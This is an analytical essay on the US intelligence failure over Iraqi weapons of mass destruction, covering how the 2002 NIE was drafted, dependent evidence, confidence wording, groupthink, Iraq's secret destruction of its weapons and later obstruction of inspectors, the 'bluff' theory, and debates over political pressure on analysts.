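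Doubt about the tankers lowers confidence in every later conclusion. If the analyst becomes only 40% sure of the tanker evidence, the chance that every step in her reasoning is correct falls to about 20%. The NIE did not disclose that its conclusions depended so heavily on one type of truck.

Later papers left out some of the doubts that the drafters had recorded. In the October NIE they had admitted that they knew little about the stockpile, and had put it at "probably" 100 tons and "possibly" 500. In a follow-up memorandum in November, the agencies acknowledged that they had almost no information on the stockpile's size, composition or location. In December the CIA reported that the agencies had low confidence in their ability to monitor Iraq's chemical program. Yet in another NIE in January 2003, as quoted in *Case Study*, they stated that Iraq had "100 to 500 metric tons of weaponized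 bulk agent".

### Four reports, or one report four times

Several weak reports can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, which means odds of 1 to 1. She then receives a report that would be three times as likely if the claim were true, so she multiplies the odds by three. With invented numbers, the difference between independent reports and repeated ones looks like this:

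| What she receives | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Four independent reports | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1 | About 99% |
| One report, repeated four times | 3 to 1 | 75% |

A depot busy with conventional ammunition could have had a tanker, extra guards and graded soil all for that one reason, so the three signs were not necessarily separate pieces of evidence. Analysts needed to ask how likely the signs were to appear together at such a depot, rather than how likely each was separately.

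Analysts also let their confidence about one weapons program raise their confidence about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and others had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Curveball's reports of mobile biological plants "pushed" them back, because a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The analyst said much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence about biological weapons. The inference was reasonable, but readers of the NIE saw high confidence about two programs and could not know that one unvetted source had contributed to both.

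Articles in the President's Daily Brief could mislead similarly when several of them drew on one source. In the example above, a president who mistook four articles about one report for four separate reports would be 99% sure of a claim that deserved 75% confidence. The commission criticized the articles' format, but this criticism doesn't show what the president believed. The Senate Intelligence Committee added that CIA analysts wrote the articles and CIA officers presented them, and that those officers might or might not explain what other agencies thought.

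### Nineteen days

The officer in charge of the NIE had Tenet's instructions by the morning of September 12, 2002, and the agencies approved and printed the document on October 1. The National Intelligence Council's guidelines allowed a "fast track" of two to three weeks, but the council's vice chairman told the Senate Intelligence Committee that an estimate finished within 60 days would be very fast, and that most took three to six months.

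Four national intelligence officers, the council's senior specialists, divided the work and began by taking language from existing papers. They circulated a draft on September 23, spent September 25 going through it with the agencies' analysts, and circulated a second draft the next day. They did not submit the estimate to peer review or to a panel of outside experts. The vice chairman thought outsiders would have changed little, because "all you could have called in is an amen chorus". He was wrong at least about the aluminum tubes, since outside centrifuge experts disputed the CIA's reading of them.

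The CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, defended the agency by complaining that the committee had taken a year to pick apart an estimate that the agencies had to write in under a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The haste did some harm, because the drafters had little time to reconsider the older papers from which they copied, but it explains only part of the failure. The agencies had been arguing about the tubes for more than a year before the drafting began. In January 2003, after three more months, they restated the size of the chemical stockpile in firmer words.

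### What "high confidence" conveyed

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for national estimates from 1952 to 1967, wrote in 1964 that the wording of an estimate should separate certain knowledge from reasoned judgment and show how sure its writers were of each judgment. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the drafters of the Iraq estimate had presented analysts' judgments as knowledge. Analysts thought Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons, but the drafters wrote that it "has" them.

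The confidence levels did little to correct this. The commission found that they were poorly explained and poorly understood. "High confidence" could mean that the agencies had strong evidence, or only that their analysts felt sure. The analysts felt sure about chemical weapons even though most of their evidence was old, indirect or ambiguous, and readers outside the agencies could not have known this from the phrase.

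Analysts also told the commission that they had leaned toward the worst case because they expected American troops to face whatever weapons Iraq had. The NIE did not mention this. By contrast, when the CIA's Counterterrorism Center wrote about possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, it told readers that it had been deliberately aggressive in connecting pieces of information. A commander deciding whether troops need protective suits has good reason to ask for the worst case, but members of Congress deciding whether to authorize a war also need to know what is most likely.

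The drafters included caveats, but some were easy to miss. On page 13 they wrote that the agencies had less direct access to Iraq's nuclear program than before the Gulf War, and knew "even less" about its current status. By then they had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding the program. INR's dissent on African uranium was even harder to find because it was printed in the wrong place.

McLaughlin rejected the charge that the CIA had pushed dissent aside. He told reporters that the NIE discussed the tubes "to a fault", and later said on CNN that anyone who read it "from cover to cover" would find ample material for serious debate. Kerr reported that McLaughlin also conceded that the key judgments needed more qualification. His defense is fair about the tubes, but it does not help with chemical weapons, on which no agency dissented. It is also weaker because the key judgments are written for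 people who will not read the rest.

Until the White House released excerpts of the NIE in July 2003, the public had only the unclassified paper that Tenet published on October 4, 2002. Richard Durbin, one of the senators who had asked for the NIE, had requested an unclassified summary so that Americans could "better understand this important issue".

### A dissent that most analysts shared

The agencies said in the key judgments that Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". In the biological section of the same document, the drafters wrote that they had "no information linking" the current drones to that use. The judgment was another case of layering, because analysts inferred the purpose of the new drones from Iraq's plans for older aircraft.

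Only the Air Force dissented, on the grounds that the drones' small size pointed to reconnaissance. Yet when the Senate Intelligence Committee interviewed analysts at other agencies, it found that many of them held much the same view:

- INR's drone analyst agreed with the Air Force. He said that his failure to join its dissent was probably an example of the speed of the process, and that the Air Force had already made the point.
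- DIA analysts also thought the small drones were mainly for reconnaissance. They saw no need to dissent because the main text, unlike the key judgments, did not say that the drones were primarily for biological weapons.
- CIA analysts thought that some of the drones were for reconnaissance or target practice. The agency explained that these roles fell outside the scope of an estimate about weapons of mass destruction.

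A reader of the NIE would have seen one agency disagreeing with all the others. The drafting process did not record the views that analysts had worked out separately. Leaving out other roles, such as reconnaissance, also changed the meaning of "probably", because readers could reasonably suppose that the agencies had considered reconnaissance and rejected it.

The drafters also wrote that Iraq's order for American mapping software "strongly suggests" an interest in attacking the United States with drones. Several CIA analysts wanted softer wording because one of them had come to believe that the order was a mistake. Their concern reached Tenet only after the agency heads had finished their review, and he kept the word "strongly" because the process was complete and the new information was unconfirmed. In a later NIE on threats to the United States, published in January 2003, the DIA and the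 Army joined the Air Force in doubting that the drones were for biological weapons.

### Was it groupthink?

The Senate Intelligence Committee attributed much of the failure to "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the bad decisions that result when members of a group try to conform to what they believe is the consensus. The committee saw several of the symptoms in the agencies' work on Iraq. People considered few alternatives, gathered information selectively, came under pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and collectively explained away facts that did not fit. The agencies had formal ways to challenge assumptions, such as "red teams" that argue the opposing case, but the committee found no sign that anyone had used them to ask whether Iraq had active weapons programs at all.

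Janis's theory describes small, cohesive groups, such as a president and his close advisers, whose members value their unity enough to keep doubts to themselves. The analysts who judged Iraq's weapons worked for several large agencies that competed with one another. The CIA tested the aluminum tubes without inviting the Department of Energy, and one of its analysts explained to the committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." This is bad analysis, but it does not look like a group protecting its unity, since DOE and INR could and did attack the CIA's position on the tubes.

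The theory fits better within single teams. The committee cited the contractors who reviewed the tubes for the CIA. They got all their information from the CIA, did not question other agencies, and finished a complex analysis in one day. There was also some pressure to conform across the agencies. The national intelligence officer for the Near East told the commission that analysts would have found it very difficult to publish the idea that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, even as a red-team exercise.

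For the agencies as a whole, a simpler explanation is that analysts started from the same history and read many of the same reports. In *Case Study*, the commission concluded that analysts knew well enough what their colleagues thought, and that the problem was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing". People can think alike without meeting or wanting to please one another. Their agreement is then weaker support than it seems, because ten analysts who rely on one report have no more evidence than one.

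The two explanations call for different remedies. If analysts had doubts and suppressed them, managers could have drawn them out by asking for them and protecting the people who voiced them. This would have helped with the drones, where doubts existed but never reached the key judgments. If analysts had few doubts, the agencies needed better information, or someone assigned to work out how Iraq would behave if it had no weapons. The chemical judgment looks more like the second case. The senior analyst who had been drifting toward doubt attributed his change of mind to Curveball's reports rather than to his colleagues.

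## Why Iraq behaved as if it had weapons to hide

Before the war, nobody in the US agencies seems to have worked out how Iraq would behave if it had already destroyed its weapons. The CIA tried to do so in its January 2006 review, *Misreading Intentions*. Other evidence of Baghdad's view comes from the FBI's 2004 conversations with Saddam in his cell and from the ISG's interviews with captured officials, which it used in *Regime Strategic Intent*, a volume of its final report. Neither set of interviews can be taken at face value. The officials expected prosecution, and the ISG noticed that many of them blamed people who were dead or had fled.

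### The secret destruction of 1991

When the Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm in April 1991, Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most. Iraq's leaders thought they could outlast them by giving up some weapons and hiding the rest. They declared parts of the chemical and missile programs and concealed the nuclear and biological ones. Hussein Kamil and Saddam's son Qusay ran the concealment through the military industry and the security services. In those first months UNSCOM often announced inspections 24 hours ahead, so officials could remove things and bring them back after the inspectors left.

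Hussein Kamil also had the weapons establishments hand their technical documents to security officers. Some of the nuclear papers traveled between Baghdad and western Iraq in a railway car, and others went to the house of a Special Republican Guard officer. The Guard's men also hid missiles and enrichment equipment, so the analysts who linked the force with banned weapons in 2002 were drawing on real past events.

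The inspections were far more thorough than Iraq's leaders had expected. In July 1991 Saddam ordered Hussein Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. The CIA review, excerpted in Time after the agency released it, says the leadership "appears to have panicked" and had also eliminated the evidence.

The secrecy made some sense that summer, because destroying the weapons in front of inspectors would have forced Iraq to admit that its declarations were false. But it also left Iraq with no good way to show that the weapons were gone. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's advisers, thought the decision to destroy them secretly had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait. Saddam himself came to regard it as a mistake, according to *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle 2009), an edition of the FBI's records.

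It is less clear whose idea it was. According to the ISG, Saddam gave the order and Hussein Kamil masterminded it. Officials in custody blamed Hussein Kamil for much of the early deception, but he was convenient to blame because relatives had killed him in 1996, soon after he came home from Jordan.

### Why a true declaration looked like a false one

Inspectors check a country's weapons declaration by estimating how many weapons it made and subtracting those it used or destroyed. In an example with invented numbers, Iraq says it made 1,000 chemical shells, fired 600 at Iran, destroyed 200 under UN supervision and destroyed the last 200 in secret. By Iraq's count no shells remain, but the inspectors can estimate only ranges from their own evidence.

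| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 950 | 1,050 |
| Fired at Iran | 500 | 700 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 200 | 200 |
| Destroyed in secret | 100 | 250 |
| Left over | 0 | 250 |

Subtracting the lowest figures for everything else from the highest figure for production gives the largest possible remainder, 1,050 − 500 − 200 − 100 = 250 shells. A government with no shells left could submit the same declaration as one that had kept 150.

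Only better evidence, such as factory logs or a burial pit where someone could count the pieces, would separate them. Iraq had destroyed part of that evidence and until 1995 was hiding much of the rest. New records could also increase the number of weapons unaccounted for, as the air force document of 1998 did by lowering the estimate of what Iraq had fired at Iran. In the example, if the estimate of shells fired fell to between 400 and 600, the highest possible remainder would rise to 350, even if Iraq's account of its present stocks was true.

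The only evidence left was Iraq's own word, which was unreliable. The Security Council had demanded a "full, final, and complete disclosure" in August 1991, and Iraq submitted more than one declaration under that name. On July 1, 1995, it admitted making biological agent in bulk but denied ever putting it into weapons, a denial it had to withdraw within weeks.

### The chicken farm

In the summer of 1995 Iraq was threatening to stop cooperating unless the Security Council lifted sanctions. On August 9, Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan, and the leadership had to guess what he would tell the UN.

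Qusay questioned the colonel in charge of the hidden documents, who soon received orders to move them out of Baghdad and burn them. His men burned papers for nearly two days and got through about a quarter. Then they were ordered to take the rest to Hussein Kamil's chicken farm, apparently to make it look as if he had hidden them. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, was about an hour from leaving Baghdad when Iraqi officials invited him to see what they had found. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if somebody had thrown dirt over them.

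The documents were genuine, but Iraq gave a false account of how they got there. To an inspector, the boxes were proof that Iraq had been hiding an archive for four years and was still lying about who had hidden it.

The CIA's reviewers judged in 2006 that Iraq had adopted "a policy of disclosure and improved cooperation" because it feared what Hussein Kamil would reveal and had decided that it could not keep up large-scale deception under sanctions. They called these moves "clumsy but genuine" and concluded that analysts had missed the change and taken the new disclosures as confirmation that Iraq could hide banned programs.

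Some evidence from inside Iraq supports this. About 500 nuclear scientists and officials signed promises not to hide equipment or documents. In 1996 the leadership made weapons scientists agree to give up any papers they had at home, and warned that it could execute those who did not. Huwaysh, the new head of military industry, issued a similar order in 1997, and his scientists turned in whole rooms full of documents. He passed these to the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, but did not know what it did with them.

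The ISG was harsher, calling Iraq's compliance a "token effort" that hid a wish to resume weapons work later. Both judgments can be right, because Iraq could have stopped hiding most of its old programs in 1995 while its leader still hoped to start new ones.

The reviewers gave two reasons why analysts missed the change. Iraq had a habit of "cheat and retreat", lying until someone caught it and then conceding a little, so nobody took a new statement at face value. And once analysts know that a government deceives well, that knowledge strongly influences everything they conclude about it. Both are fair reasons for doubting what Iraq said, but weaker reasons for overlooking what the inspectors were finding. Even the VX traces and the 1998 air force document concerned old weapons, and analysts could have noticed that no discovery pointed to anything newer. Noticing this would not have settled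 the matter, especially after inspections stopped.

The National Security Archive learned of the review from a footnote in the Senate committee's 2006 report and waited almost six years for the CIA to release it. Much of the text is still secret. The reviewers described the Iraqi side, which analysts had failed to consider, as "a paranoid dictatorship", and that paranoia is the starting point for explaining Iraq's later obstruction.

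### The cheater's dilemma

After Iraq handed over the chicken farm documents, UNSCOM concluded that the country's highest officials had directed the deception. It began searching more for documents than for weapons, and turned to sites connected with the most senior people in Iraq. The UN also destroyed al-Hakam, the main biological plant, and other dual-use facilities. According to the ISG, Iraq learned to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war.

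In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes the problem Iraq's leaders faced in deciding how much to reveal. Further revelations made it unlikely that the UN would lift sanctions, but continued denial also prevented it. Each admission proved that the last declaration had been false. A government in that position may stop making admissions even if it has little left to reveal.

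Saddam also had less reason to satisfy the inspectors if he could weaken the sanctions by other means. In 1996 Iraq accepted the UN's oil-for-food program, which let it sell oil to buy food, medicine and other supplies, and by 1998 the revenue had reached $5.11 billion a year. Saddam used oil contracts to win support on the Security Council, particularly from Russia and France. The Iraq Survey Group judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping sanctions in practice.

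How real the dilemma was depends on whether full disclosure would have brought relief from sanctions. The original 1991 resolution tied Iraq's right to export oil to its disarmament. In December 1999 the Security Council offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated in settling the remaining questions, and Saddam halted oil exports to try to stop the resolution from passing. He may have thought the offer worthless, but he chose to avoid inspections when another route was open, and the dilemma alone does not explain that choice.

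### The leader's own safety

The scholar Gregory Koblentz argues that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s mainly to shield the organizations that kept Saddam alive and in power. The Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard had hidden weapons documents and also protected him. To learn how they hid papers, inspectors had to study their guards, communications and movements, the same information that anyone planning to kill Saddam would have wanted.

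Saddam Hussein took threats to his security very seriously. He said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, for fear that the Americans would locate him. Ministers rode to meetings in vehicles with blacked-out windows, without knowing where they were going. In December 1996 an assassination attempt seriously wounded his elder son, Uday. Some of the American threat was real. The CIA had backed efforts to overthrow him, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to collect intelligence on Iraq.

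The most direct testimony appears in a Taipei Times opinion piece (2004), in which an Iraqi officer claimed that after 1995 Iraq blocked inspectors only when it thought their actions directly threatened the president. He also claimed to have intercepted conversations in which Duelfer, then at UNSCOM, and American officials discussed removing Saddam. The piece attacks Duelfer, and the officer had an interest in making Iraq look reasonable, so he probably overstated the case by saying "only".

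The pattern of the disputes supports him to some extent. From 1994 until they left in 1998, inspectors monitored nearly 200 sites that might have been useful to a biological program. The most bitter arguments were about access to presidential palaces and similar places, and the UN had to negotiate a special agreement in 1998 to inspect them. If Iraq had been protecting weapons plants, the worst obstruction should have been at industrial sites, unless Iraq had moved the work into the palaces, as a suspicious inspector would think.

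Before 1995, Iraq obstructed the inspectors because it was hiding the banned documents and equipment they were looking for. Fear for Saddam's safety explains little of its behavior in those years.

### Orders that subordinates had to guess

Braut-Hegghammer thinks principal-agent problems made the dilemma worse. These arise when the people carrying out an order have their own interests and know things that the person giving it does not. She has since used new Iraqi records to study how officials disagreed over what to disclose and what to deny, according to an abstract of her seminar.

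The ISG's interviews contain many examples of conflicting messages about cooperation. From 1991 Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, led the committee that managed relations with the inspectors, and he wanted to trade cooperation for concessions. Hussein Kamil went around him to Saddam and claimed that UNSCOM wanted to destroy purely civilian factories, when the plants were dual-use. In 1993 Hussein Kamil told a large audience of weapons scientists that the programs would resume and expand once the inspectors left. That same year, an employee of the military industry had to sign a statement that he was under orders to obey the UN's restrictions and could die for breaking them. A scientist who received both messages would have had trouble knowing what to tell an inspector.

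Asking Saddam for clarification was dangerous. In 1982, when he invited ideas for ending the war with Iran, his health minister suggested that Saddam step down temporarily. Saddam had the minister executed and sent the dismembered body to the minister's wife. Officials therefore tried to guess what Saddam wanted, and often relied on old instructions. He became more reclusive after 1998, and Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan said it sometimes took three days to reach him.

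Ramadan headed the committee that dealt with inspectors in 2002. He said he had not known how far his authority went, and that factory managers had blocked inspectors even after Saddam changed his policy, because they assumed he wanted it. This account may be true, but it would also clear Ramadan of responsibility. Such confusion can explain a locked gate or contradictory answers, but not Saddam's own decisions to suspend cooperation in 1998.

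### Did Saddam bluff?

The best-known explanation is that Saddam wanted the world to think he had weapons because he was afraid of Iran. The FBI gave this explanation in its account of the interrogation, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Saddam Hussein lied about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2009) repeated it when the interview records came out. The ISG similarly thought that Saddam had acted publicly as if Iraq retained some capability, because he wanted to deter his neighbors while getting sanctions lifted, and that he never resolved the contradiction.

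Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's ground offensives in the 1980s and that the threat of them had kept the coalition out of Baghdad in 1991. Iran remained his main enemy, and in April 2001 it fired more than 60 missiles at a base in Iraq used by the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer testified that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq had the weapons, mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether it did.

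The claim needs testing against what Iraq actually did.

| Iraq's conduct | How well it fits a bluff | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed weapons in secret without proof (1991) | Well, since it left outsiders unsure | It had not declared the weapons and feared discovery |
| Admitted past programs and ordered scientists to give up documents (1995 to 1997) | Badly, since it removed doubt | It wanted sanctions lifted |
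| Saddam declared in a speech that Iraq could not give up strategic weapons if its neighbors did not (June 2000) | Very well. He told interrogators that he had meant to influence Iran and the UN | He may have been claiming a right to have weapons later |
| Left senior officers unsure whether Iraq had weapons (until late 2002) | Well | He shared secrets with almost nobody |
| Let inspectors back in (November 2002) | Badly, since they might expose the bluff | An American attack had become the greater danger |

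The word "bluff" also covers several possible motives. Saddam may have wanted Iran to believe he had weapons, or only to be unsure. Or he may have wanted to hide Iraq's weaknesses from Iran, which would have been a reason to keep inspectors out whether or not Iraq had anything to hide from them.

Supporters of the bluff explanation often cite a statement to the FBI that fits this last meaning best. On June 11, 2004, Saddam said that Iraq could have survived another American strike, and that he saw this as "less of a threat than exposing themselves to Iran", according to the FBI report quoted in *FBI: Saddam Feared Iran More Than U.S. Attack*. The ISG likewise reported that he thought inspections would reveal Iraq's vulnerability, and that he compared this to a warrior disabling a strong arm by striking the wrist. Neither remark is a confession that he had pretended to have weapons, and in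 the FBI interviews he consistently denied that Iraq still had them.

Saddam's statements to the FBI are imperfect evidence. The June 11 meeting was one of five "casual conversations", which his interrogator, George Piro, wrote up in the third person. Saddam knew that Piro represented a government that also distrusted Iran, so he had some incentive to stress his fear of Iran.

The ISG's supporting testimony is weaker still. Part of it came from Ali Hasan al-Majid, a close adviser known as "Chemical Ali", who recalled Saddam saying privately that the "better part of war was deceiving". In the same volume, the ISG singled out al-Majid as the extreme case of an uncooperative witness, who talked at length but avoided almost every sensitive subject. Another former minister thought Saddam's ego had kept him from admitting that the programs had come to nothing, but said Saddam never spoke openly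 about bluffing.

Iran also worried Iraq's leaders less than the bluff explanation suggests. They considered it their main enemy, but none of those the ISG interviewed described it as an imminent danger between 1991 and 2003. They thought their troops were at least as good as Iran's and expected to have warning of any invasion, although they also thought a long attack would eventually overrun them.

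On this evidence, Saddam probably found the doubt about his weapons useful, but creating it was probably not his main reason for obstructing inspectors. Fear for his security better explains the disputes of the late 1990s, and the doubt lasted because Iraq had not kept proof that it destroyed its weapons in 1991.

### What Saddam expected from Washington

Saddam's distrust of the United States also made cooperation seem less worthwhile to him. In 1986 he learned that Washington had secretly supplied missiles to Iran, and he concluded that it was out to get him personally. If the Americans would keep trying to remove him no matter what he disclosed, disclosure could only help them find him.

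Saddam did not act as if he were certain of this. Between 1994 and 1998 senior Iraqis repeatedly told Ekeus and Duelfer that Iraq wanted a dialogue and could be Washington's "best friend in the region bar none". The ISG thought these approaches failed because Iraq insisted on keeping both Saddam and the option of having weapons again. Saddam later complained that the United States had refused to listen. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* quotes a former CIA officer as saying of the approaches shortly before the invasion that the Iraqis "really thought they could cut a deal". Washington rejected every approach, so nobody can know what Saddam would have conceded.

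The newspaper also reported that Saddam misread American intentions partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. He may therefore have assumed that Washington already knew he had no weapons, taken its accusations as a pretext, and seen little point in disproving them.

Saddam Hussein expected hostility but not an invasion. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, after the inspectors left, and he came to regard those strikes as the worst he would face. He told subordinates that the United States had achieved all it wanted in the Gulf by establishing a military presence there, and that it was too afraid of casualties to invade. He also overestimated how far Russia, France and China would restrain the United States.

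The attacks of September 11, 2001 did not change Saddam's mind at first. His ministers recommended a public statement of condolence, fearing that silence would link Iraq with al-Qaeda. He refused, because the United States had never apologized for the suffering of Iraqis under sanctions, but he let Aziz send private condolences to a few Americans. According to The Independent's summary of the ISG's findings, Saddam grasped what had changed only after Bush placed Iraq in an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and by the time he let the inspectors return it was "far too late".

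Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor (2006) reported that about three months before the invasion, Saddam Hussein stunned his top commanders by telling them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. He later told George Piro, his FBI interrogator, that he had "miscalculated" Bush's intentions and had expected a limited attack.

Saddam was also poorly informed about his own army. Commanders who feared for their lives exaggerated their units' readiness, and by then he had mostly stopped visiting to check. At a meeting in late 2002, Qusay assured him that Iraq was ten times more powerful than in 1991. Saddam did not reply when Huwaysh said that it was 100 times weaker, because the people were not ready to fight.

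## Whether political pressure shaped the judgments

Critics of the Bush administration think that American analysts told their superiors what they wanted to hear, for reasons such as pleasing them or avoiding an argument, much as Saddam's commanders did with him because they feared for their lives. The Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and the WMD Commission in 2005 both reported finding no evidence that analysts had done this.

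### What the inquiries meant by pressure

In *Case Study*, the commission first asked whether political pressure to reach a particular conclusion had changed any of the analysts' judgments. The analysts it interviewed "universally" said no. The officers who drafted the NIE said that policymakers had said nothing to them about its conclusions and had pressed them only to meet the deadline. Even a former head of INR, the one agency that rejected the nuclear judgment, said that policymakers had never pushed for the "right" answer.

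The commission then applied a broader definition from the CIA's ombudsman for politicization, an official who hears complaints about political bias. It also covers intelligence officers who skew their work, deliberately or not, to please policymakers. The ombudsman thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the CIA's history, but he meant the pressure of writing so much, for so long, for such senior readers. He found no sign that the pressure had changed their judgments.

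The commission did not count tight deadlines or repeated questions from officials as politicization, even when the officials disliked the answers or wanted support for a policy. That is reasonable, since a government considering war ought to question its intelligence closely. But questions can still distort what the agencies produce. The commission noticed that the CIA often answered an official's question with another article in its daily reports, so one official's interest could make a subject look more important to every reader.

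Analysts' denials are strong evidence that nobody ordered them to change a conclusion, but much weaker evidence against subtle influence, because an analyst who had leaned toward the expected answer without noticing would also deny being pressured. The commission thought some analysts had sensed that challenges to the consensus would be unwelcome, and analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons center, said their managers rewarded judgments that fitted it. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytic directorate. The commission took this to mean the problem was not specific to Iraq. But the survey was taken a year after the invasion, so it is a poor measure of the mood in 2002.

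Members of the Senate committee disagreed about how far they had settled the question of political pressure. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, Roberts wrote on behalf of several members that they had found "quite the opposite" of undue influence, while Rockefeller and others wanted further investigation.

### The case that analysts bent

Paul Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005. After retiring, he accused the administration in *Foreign Affairs* of politicizing intelligence. According to the journal's summary, carried in beSpacific's *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, officials also disregarded the agencies' expertise and chose unrepresentative raw reports to make their public case.

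The Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* is the transcript of a discussion in which Pillar explained how influence could work without orders. He said that both inquiries had basically asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms. This undersells the commission's broader definition, but he was right that it relied heavily on what analysts said about themselves. He described three less direct routes:

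- Officials' questions can draw the agencies' effort toward one side of an issue.
- Dozens of analysts can each shade their wording slightly to suit the political climate, without being aware of it.
- Managers can let drafts that suit current policy through review more easily than drafts that do not.

The commission had noticed the third of these, but Pillar complained that it had not asked managers why they did it. He thought they wanted to avoid giving policymakers unwelcome papers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* replied that this amounted to politicization by the agencies themselves. The reply is fair about who was to blame, but the ombudsman's definition covers this behavior, and a reader of the estimate would be misled either way.

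Pillar was almost certainly also a witness, since the commission quoted an unnamed holder of his post. This witness said that a "zeitgeist" of official interest in Iraq's weapons had surrounded the analysts, who increasingly believed that war was inevitable. The witness did not see how they could have reached a different conclusion from the intelligence they had.

Joshua Rovner's MIT dissertation, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), helps explain why leaders would interfere with intelligence when they could ignore what they dislike. Rovner argues that leaders who commit themselves to a controversial policy need help selling it at home, and that intelligence agencies are unusually persuasive allies because people assume they know secrets. Leaders may then intervene directly, by rewarding or threatening analysts over particular conclusions, or indirectly,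 by sending tacit signals about the answer they want. The theory fits an administration that was seeking support for a war, but it doesn't prove that anyone interfered.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, relied on the timing of the estimates. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) contains excerpts from a study it had published in January of that year. The study concluded that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 NIE "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence that began sometime in 2002. It listed five signs of unusual pressure, which differ a good deal in strength:

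| Sign | How far it supports the charge |
|---|---|
| Vice President Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA | Somewhat. They could have intimidated analysts, or only questioned them |
| Officials' demands for raw intelligence | Somewhat. They suggest distrust of the analysts' conclusions |
| A separate intelligence operation in the Pentagon | Fairly strongly, but mainly on Iraq and al-Qaeda |
| The speed of the NIE | Hardly. Senators set the deadline |
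| The number of dissents | Hardly. Agencies that disagreed were able to say so |

The CIA also caused some of the haste. In July 2002 the Senate committee's chairman asked for an estimate on covert action that would include Iraq's weapons. The CIA's congressional office did not pass the request to the officers responsible for weapons, who could otherwise have started work before September.

When the Senate committee reported in July, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) asked what besides political pressure could explain why the changes in the 2002 judgments all pointed to a greater threat. New reports, such as those on the tubes and the trucks, explain some of these changes, but not the higher estimate of the chemical stockpile, whose size no report had measured.

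Joseph Cirincione, who worked on that Carnegie study, attacked the WMD Commission in *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005). He asked why the same managers, using the same methods, had produced more cautious estimates before 2002. He also pointed out that two WINPAC analysts had lost their positions after challenging the agency's claims, one about Curveball and the other about chemical weapons. Both cases are disturbing, but they date from late 2003, when the agency was protecting a judgment it had already published. They are better evidence of why it was slow to admit the mistake than of how it made the mistake.

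Cirincione also complained that the commission had apparently questioned no senior official outside the agencies. It did interview several policymakers, but only about how the agencies reached and communicated their judgments. His complaint about the case of a CIA officer who had sued the agency was better founded. The officer claimed that his superiors told him to falsify his reporting, and the commission cited a newspaper article about the lawsuit without discussing the claim, which remains unproven.

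### What the Energy Department did not want to say

The clearest sign that the approach of war affected an agency's position is the Department of Energy's vote. DOE rejected the centrifuge argument but still joined the majority in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. *Case Study* found DOE's remaining evidence too weak to support that conclusion. DOE conceded that nothing tied the magnets Iraq was seeking to nuclear work, and no other agency used the reports of uranium purchases in Africa to support the conclusion.

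The officer in charge of the nuclear section questioned DOE about its reasoning at the drafting meeting but still did not fully understand it. Another former senior intelligence officer said that DOE's position "made sense politically but not substantively". The DOE analyst at the meeting denied that anyone had put political pressure on the department, directly or indirectly. But he also told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

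The remark has two plausible readings. DOE may have been reluctant to undercut the administration's case, or it may have feared being blamed if it dismissed a program that American troops then found. Analysts everywhere had a similar fear of another surprise like that of 1991. In either case, DOE let something besides the evidence influence what it was willing to say, and the commission's finding that no analytic judgment changed under pressure does not adequately address this.

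DOE's vote also made the case in the estimate look much stronger. If DOE had dissented, CIA and DIA would probably still have formed a majority with the agencies that agreed with them about the tubes, but the government's leading nuclear experts would have joined INR in rejecting the conclusion. The phrase "most agencies" covered two incompatible arguments. CIA and DIA's conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its program depended on the tubes, which DOE thought were irrelevant to the program.

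### Jervis's reply

Robert Jervis began his study of the Iraq failure believing that political pressure was largely to blame, but he changed his mind. He explained why in a 2010 letter to The New York Review of Books, answering a critical review by the writer Thomas Powers. He argued that the agencies reached most of their conclusions before political pressure mounted, and that foreign intelligence services reached similar ones, even in countries that opposed the war. He added that the American agencies most exposed to political pressure dissented from parts of the weapons judgments, and that the CIA refused to endorse the administration's claims about Saddam and al-Qaeda.

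The first argument is right about chemical and biological weapons. The agencies had suspected for years that Iraq was hiding them, and the Carnegie study itself dated the overestimates of those programs to before 2002. The argument is less convincing about the nuclear program, because in December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps toward rebuilding it.

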